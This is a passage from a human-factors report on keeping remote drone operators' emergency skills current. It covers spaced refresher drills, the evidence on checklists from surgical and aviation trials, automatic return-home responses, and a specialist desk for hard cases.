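The best gap between practice sessions depends on how long the skill has to last. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught a set of facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts up to three and a half months later, and tested them up to a year after the review. For a test one week after the review, the best gap was 20 to 40 percent of that week, or one to three days. For a test a year after the review, it was 5 to 10 percent of the year, or about three to five weeks.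 People remembered more as the gap approached the best length, and gradually less as it grew beyond that.

For an operator who finishes training in January, this suggests a first refresher in February. The facts in the experiment are similar to those an operator must remember, such as the 15-second rule or the order of calls, but the result may not hold for a whole procedure. A comparison cited by the American Heart Association gives some support for spacing out training in procedures. Ambulance staff who learned to resuscitate children in four weekly sessions were better at two of the skills three months later than staff who trained on two consecutive days, but no better at chest compressions.

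### Testing as practice

Retrieving a skill from memory helps people keep it, often more than the same time spent on further instruction. *The Effect of Testing on Skills Learning* (Kromann, Jensen and Ringsted, 2009) compared two versions of a four-hour resuscitation course for medical students. One version was all instruction and practice, while the other replaced the last half hour with a test. Two weeks later, students who had taken the test scored 83 percent on a simulated case, compared with 73 percent for the others. Only 81 of the 140 students volunteered for that assessment, and two weeks is a short time over which to measure retention.

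A refresher should therefore begin with the operator attempting the drill, without a briefing or a look at the procedure. The operator benefits from recalling the steps, and the company gets a first-attempt score, which best indicates readiness. In many refreshers, an instructor explains the procedure before anyone tries it. Operators then perform better that day, but they are partly repeating what they have just heard.

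The Dutch experiment with unpredictable practice showed that varying when and how the fault appears also helps. A test that always starts with a frozen display on the same aircraft would give the operator no practice in finding the fault.

### Watching instead of doing

Arthur and colleagues also tested whether videos, which are cheaper than simulator time, can replace it. During the eight-week break, one group returned to the laboratory each week to watch a video of about ten minutes. Each video showed someone playing the game badly, explained the mistake, and then showed the right way to play. A second group could watch the same videos online if they wished, and a third had no access to them.

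The videos did not help people retain the mission they had practiced, but viewers scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on the unfamiliar mission than people who had watched nothing. They kept that advantage when everyone played the mission again after four more practice sessions. Some viewers had chosen to watch the videos and others had to, so part of the advantage may come from motivation. Spreading out the original training helped people retain the practiced mission but did not help with the unfamiliar one, so a company might want to use both methods. Hands-on practice preserves the drill, and examples of mishandled contingencies could prepare operators for a lost link that differs from it.

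Only 22 of the 76 participants with optional access opened any of the videos, even though the experimenters offered cash bonuses of $75 and $50 for the two best scores after the break. Those who watched were more confident and more eager to learn than those who did not, but no more able. A company that only puts its refresher material online would probably reach the operators who need it least.

### A yearly plan for ten contingencies

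Combining these findings with Tatel's retention line gives an estimate of how much practice an operator needs. Suppose a company has ten drills, covering the seven kinds of contingency described earlier and three combinations, such as a lost link followed by a traffic conflict. As in the earlier example, trainees average 80 points at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 65. The company wants the average score on every drill to stay at or above 75 points, the average at which about 84 percent of operators would pass.

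That floor allows a loss of 0.5 standard deviations. On the line for accuracy, the loss reaches 0.5 when

0.25 + 0.08 × months = 0.50

which gives 3.1 months. Each drill therefore needs a refresher every three months, or 40 drills a year for each operator.

The ambulance trial suggests allowing 15 minutes for a drill. An operator could make one unaided attempt, hear a short correction and try again. The 40 drills would take ten hours a year, and the company could fit them into monthly sessions:

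- In January the operator practices three of the drills, in February another three, and in March the remaining four.
- The cycle starts again in April, so that every drill comes round once a quarter.
- Each session lasts 45 to 60 minutes, plus about ten minutes to set up the simulator.

The yearly total is 12 hours per operator, or 0.8 percent of 1,500 console hours. For newly trained operators, the company should schedule another round of all ten drills about a month after the course, which adds two and a half hours in the first year.

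If the procedures fade at half the average rate, the equation becomes 0.25 + 0.04 × months = 0.50, and the interval doubles to a little over six months. Each operator then needs 20 drills a year. Sessions every other month would be enough, and the total falls to six hours. Drill time excludes setup. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed rate of forgetting.

| Assumed rate of forgetting | Longest interval | Refreshers per drill each year | Drill time per year |
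|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average rate | 6.2 months | 2 | 5 hours |
| Average rate for accuracy | 3.1 months | 4 | 10 hours |
| Rate for laboratory tasks | 2.4 months | 5 | 12.5 hours |
| Army formula, very good checklist | 2.6 weeks | about 20 | about 50 hours |

The Army row shows how much practice it would take to keep 84 percent of operators error-free, a stricter standard, assuming that every drill has the same score as the lost link. By contrast, accuracy never falls to the floor on the flat line for military and transport tasks, and one refresher a year would be more than enough. The trial by Anderson and colleagues also suggests that a strict standard requires frequent practice, since only a quarter of participants who practiced every three months could perform excellent CPR.

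A company could record first attempts to find out which row applies, but this would take a long time. After six months without practice, the average operator would score about 73 points at the average rate of forgetting and 75 at half that rate. With 50 operators, the margin of error on one drill's average is about 2.8 points either way, larger than the difference. It would be sensible to begin with quarterly refreshers and lengthen the interval for a drill only after several rounds of good first attempts. Not having to guess is worth the six extra hours a year.

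Training operators to a higher level would have a larger effect than changing the schedule. If overlearning raised the average from 80 to 85 points, and scores faded at the same monthly rate, the average would take more than nine months to fall to 75. A higher starting level would also help with surprise. If an unannounced failure lowers scores by 0.61 standard deviations, the smallest effect that Landman and colleagues found, an average of 80 would drop to about 71 even just after a refresher, so no schedule could keep it above 75. With an average of 90 at the end of training, an operator surprised three months after a refresher would still score about 79.

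Instructor time may cost more than operator time. Silva and colleagues estimate that CPR practice on a simulator with automatic feedback costs $18 per student from the second year, compared with $27 for a conventional class, because a technician replaces the instructor. A ground-station simulator could also score many drills automatically. It might miss weak understanding like that of the Langley trainees, which showed only when they had to explain their actions aloud, so an instructor should still sit in on some sessions.

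Current rules require much less than this plan. Under Part 107, remote pilots of small drones in the United States must complete recurrent training every 24 months, but they can do it online without practicing any drills. The basic European Union certificate for remote pilots is valid for five years. The FAA's proposed Part 108, which would cover routine flights beyond visual line of sight, was still under federal review as of Ryan's report. NASA's 90-day currency rule comes closest to the quarterly interval, but operators can satisfy it with uneventful flights.

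## How far checklists and automatic responses can replace remembered skill

Checklists prevent most missed steps, software already handles most abnormal events by carrying out the aircraft's contingency plan, and a specialist desk takes the hard cases. A drone company could argue that its operators therefore have so little to remember that they don't need twelve hours of drills a year, but they still have to notice the problem, find the right checklist and judge whether the automatic response is working. In a few contingencies, they have to act before there is time to read anything.

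### Checklists in simulated crises

The best evidence on checklists in emergencies comes from medicine. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) reports a trial in which 17 operating-room teams managed 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with checklists available and the other half from memory. According to *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, 2024), reviewers scored the teams on 47 key steps. Teams missed 23 percent of the steps from memory and 6 percent with the checklists, and every team did better with them.

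A lost-link response has six steps. If operators missed steps at the same rates as in the surgical data, and each miss were independent of the others, about 21 percent would complete the procedure without error from memory and 69 percent with a checklist. The Army's questionnaire gave 8 and 58 percent for the same procedure eight weeks after practice. The two estimates measure different things, but both suggest that a checklist makes a large difference. The surgical estimate is based on much better data.

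In *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department*, Dryver, Forberg and colleagues (2021) tested 41 resuscitation teams during working shifts in four Swedish hospitals and found an even larger effect. The median team carried out 39 percent of the necessary treatments without a checklist and 86 percent with one. Physicians ordered the standard initial treatment in 73 of the 76 simulations, so memory was enough for the first step, and the checklists presumably helped most with the rarer treatments that come next. Twelve of the 38 simulations without a checklist ended because the team ran out of ideas, compared with four of the 38 with one.

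A checklist is less useful to people who can't perform the steps on it. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a trial in primary care clinics in which checklists made no significant difference to performance. Staff used the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly 76 percent of the time, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient by hand. A remote operator would face a similar problem if a checklist required sending the return order from a backup station that the operator hadn't logged in to for a year.

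Gawande reports that some clinicians put their checklists down in the middle of a crisis, while others got better at using them over the day, and concludes that staff need training in how to use them. Who should read the list aloud was an open question. An operator working alone has to read it while watching the aircraft.

None of these researchers varied the time since participants had last practiced, so the trials don't show whether a checklist slows forgetting or only compensates for it. The best hint is that performance on the pre-take-off check, which used a checklist, barely declined in the study by Childs and colleagues.

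### Choosing the right checklist

Finding the right checklist was easier in both trials than it would be in a real emergency. In the Swedish trial, the investigator opened the correct one, and the teams knew in advance that the diagnosis would be obvious.

Airline pilots who had to choose a checklist themselves often chose the wrong one. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au described five failures to Boeing 737 pilots sitting in front of a poster of the cockpit. The pilots had their airline's handbook of emergency checklists but did not know Au was testing their emergency procedures. For a surging engine, only two of 15 pilots reached the right checklist, one of them after Au happened to say "surging". Pilots who worried most about the banging noises turned to the checklist for fire and severe damage, and those who worried about the temperature turned to checklists for overheating.

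Au counted 23 selection errors across the five scenarios and attributed 20 of them to pilots focusing on a single cue. None of the failures had its own warning light, which made the choice unusually hard, and the pilots worked alone instead of in pairs. But a remote operator may also be alone, and a frozen position on the screen could mean a failed workstation, a lost downlink or an aircraft that has stopped moving, each of which would need a different response.

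Software can choose the checklist when sensors can identify the fault. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, reviewed 81 airliner accidents for Boeing and estimated that electronic checklists would have prevented about 8 of them if pilots had to pick a checklist from a menu, and about 15 if the aircraft's sensors brought up the right one. The sensor-based version also confirmed that pilots had set the correct switches, so better selection accounts for only part of the difference. The estimates are the judgement of two Boeing employees, who Boorman acknowledges were not unbiased.

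Sensors can't identify every fault. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) separates alerted checklists, which correspond to a condition the aircraft has detected, from un-alerted ones, which pilots must find themselves. An AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis would be most valuable for un-alerted checklists, but also least reliable there, because it would have the same ambiguous readings as the operator. An operator who had forgotten how the faults differ could only accept its suggestion. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) raises a similar concern about much simpler software, warning that checklists that track skipped items may solve some problems and create others.

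A simpler remedy is to write some checklists for symptoms. The surgical set included two for patients whose blood pressure or oxygen had fallen dangerously for no known reason. A drone company could write one for "aircraft not where expected", in which the operator would check the tablet and the airspace display first and then work toward a diagnosis.

Some emergencies have no suitable checklist. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, reviewed 107 incidents that airline pilots had reported to a US safety database. Only 22 were textbook emergencies, usually a single fault that pilots had practiced in the simulator and that had a good checklist. Crews handled 25 of the 107 incidents well, and most of those were textbook cases. In another incident, a crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing, followed a checklist written only for use in flight, and ran off the taxiway.

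Pilots file these reports voluntarily and may be more likely to write about an emergency that went badly, so the share of textbook cases in the reports is not a reliable estimate for flying in general. The pattern still matters for remote operators, because a single, well-understood fault is also the easiest kind for software to handle. As software takes over the textbook cases, a larger share of the emergencies left to the operator will be ones that no checklist fits.

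### What an automatic response leaves to the operator

When a drone turns for home by itself, the operator has to judge whether the plan is working. Suppose the drone is 8 nautical miles from home, flies at 40 knots and has 15 minutes of battery left. In still air it would arrive in 12 minutes. Against a 12-knot headwind it would need about 17, so it has to land somewhere else. Software can do this calculation if it has an accurate wind reading. Otherwise the operator has to notice the drone's slow progress, realize it won't reach home and choose a closer site while the drone has enough battery to get there.

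If both links have failed, the operator can only track the aircraft and report its position, and a checklist with the right phone numbers works well for this.

Automatic responses that work may also give the operator some practice. If software fully handles 99 of every 100 abnormal events, an operator who has to step in 0.3 times a year will see about 30 automatic responses a year, or one in every 50 hours at the console. That is often enough to keep up the skill of checking them. But an automatic response would fail only once in more than three years on average, and the operator might have stopped checking by then. Some pilots in Burian and Barshi's reports feared that false alarms would have the same effect. In one aircraft type, false alarms were so common that a pilot expected crews to start ignoring real smoke warnings.

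A company could turn each automatic response into a short drill. Before looking at the outcome, the operator would say where the aircraft should be in two minutes and what they would do if it were somewhere else. Thirty two-minute drills a year would take an hour in total. Nobody appears to have tested this with remote operators, but it follows from Casner and colleagues' suggestion that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following what the automation is doing.

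*Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* cites researchers who argue that remote pilots may manoeuvre more aggressively because they would not be hurt in a crash. If so, some operators might override a sound automatic plan too readily.

### A specialist desk

A company could also send every hard case to a few specialists, each of whom would see far more emergencies than any one operator. The company in the earlier example has 50 operators and 15 events a year that need a person. Five specialists, each working 1,500 hours a year, could keep one seat filled for about 20 hours a day. The table uses the exposure formula and Tatel's accuracy line, with annual refreshers.

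| Who handles the events | Events per person per year | Mean time since last practice | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 operators | 0.3 | 5.4 months | 55% |
| Five specialists | 3 | 2.7 months | 70% |
| Five specialists, counting only one of the seven kinds of event | 0.4 | 5.2 months | 56% |
| Five specialists, fleet ten times larger | 30 | 0.4 months | 82% |
| Five specialists, fleet ten times larger, one kind of event | 4.3 | 2.2 months | 73% |

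Pooling emergencies among specialists increases exposure tenfold but maintains skill much less than that increase suggests. Three events a year would maintain skills that every emergency uses, such as finding the right aircraft and calling air traffic control, but not the response to a failed motor, because each specialist would handle one only about once in two years. Only a very large fleet produces enough motor failures to maintain that response.

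The larger benefit is in training. Giving each of 50 operators 12 hours of practice a year takes 600 hours, which would be enough to give each of five specialists 120 hours. Specialists would also have about 500 quiet hours between real events, when they could drill at the desk.

Specialists should also be less surprised. They know that every call is an emergency, so they are more like the pilots whom Landman and colleagues warned about the stall. The operator who makes the call still has to notice the problem without warning.

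Calling a specialist takes time. Suppose the specialist takes 10 seconds to answer, the operator needs 20 seconds to explain, and the specialist needs another 30 to find the aircraft and understand its situation. These assumed times add up to a minute, in which a delivery drone flying at Zipline's average speed would cover almost a mile. For a large aircraft, that is half of the two minutes within which Thompson and colleagues wanted controllers to receive the new route. Sending the aircraft's data to the desk automatically would shorten the explanation.

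The desk also can't handle an emergency that affects the whole fleet. This company would have about 200 aircraft in the air at once. If a storm closed the area and each aircraft needed a minute of attention, one specialist would take more than three hours, while ten operators with 20 aircraft each would take 20 minutes. The operators therefore have to stay able to handle a weather closure themselves.

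### Sorting contingencies by the time available

An aid is useful only if the operator can use it in time. With a good alarm, an operator might need 5 seconds to turn to the right aircraft, 10 to open the checklist and 15 to read and carry out the first lines, about 30 seconds in all. A handover takes about a minute on the assumptions above, and longer if the operator first tries to solve the problem alone. The next table sorts the contingencies by these times. Only the 15-second rule comes from a real procedure, and the other placements are judgements.

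| Time available | Contingencies | Aids that fit | Skill the operator must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 seconds | Traffic that the software has not detected; lost workstation link under Langley's 15-second rule; drift towards the edge of the permitted area; flight termination near people | An alarm and a single, clearly marked control | Recognizing the situation, the first command, and the conditions that justify cutting the motors |
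| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | Failed motor; rapidly draining battery | A checklist that opens by itself | Telling similar faults apart, and judging whether the aircraft can reach home |
| More than 2 minutes, one aircraft | Lost link with an automatic return and plenty of battery; planned diversion | A checklist and the specialist desk | Noticing when the aircraft departs from its plan, and knowing when to call |
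| More than 2 minutes, many aircraft | Weather closure | Software that ranks landing sites | Deciding which aircraft to deal with first |

People may overestimate how often they are too rushed for a checklist. Au cites a United Airlines study of emergency descents in which crews who worked from memory sometimes forgot to deploy the speedbrake. Crews who used the checklist took longer to complete the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner. In a simulation described in *Emergency Airway Management*, anaesthetists with a visual aid decided to open a blocked airway through the neck 8.5 seconds sooner on average. Participants in both studies knew what the emergency was, but an operator who has not yet recognized a traffic conflict gets no such benefit from a checklist or visual aid.

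For emergencies that leave less than 30 seconds to respond, airlines have pilots memorize the first few actions and then turn to the checklist. The memorized part should be very short. Burian notes that people remember a series of actions as a single unit and may lose their place if they are interrupted, and interruptions are likely for an operator with 19 other aircraft. In Au's study, many pilots who restarted two failed engines from memory added steps of their own, and some were willing to let the engines overheat.

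A company can also give operators more time to respond to a contingency. If Langley's drone turned for home by itself soon after losing the workstation link, the operator would have minutes to check its progress and would no longer have to remember the 15-second rule. Detecting silent traffic automatically would have a similar effect on what is probably the most demanding contingency in the table.

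This sorting could reduce the training in the earlier plan. If four of the ten drills demand a remembered response, the company could keep those quarterly and run the other six twice a year with the checklist available. That would cut the total from 40 drills a year to 28, and from ten hours of practice to seven. In the six slower drills, operators should start from an unexplained symptom and find the checklist themselves, because the checklist can't do that for them. Twice a year would still match or exceed what airline pilots get, since they practice emergency procedures twice a year or less, according to Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2003) in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*.
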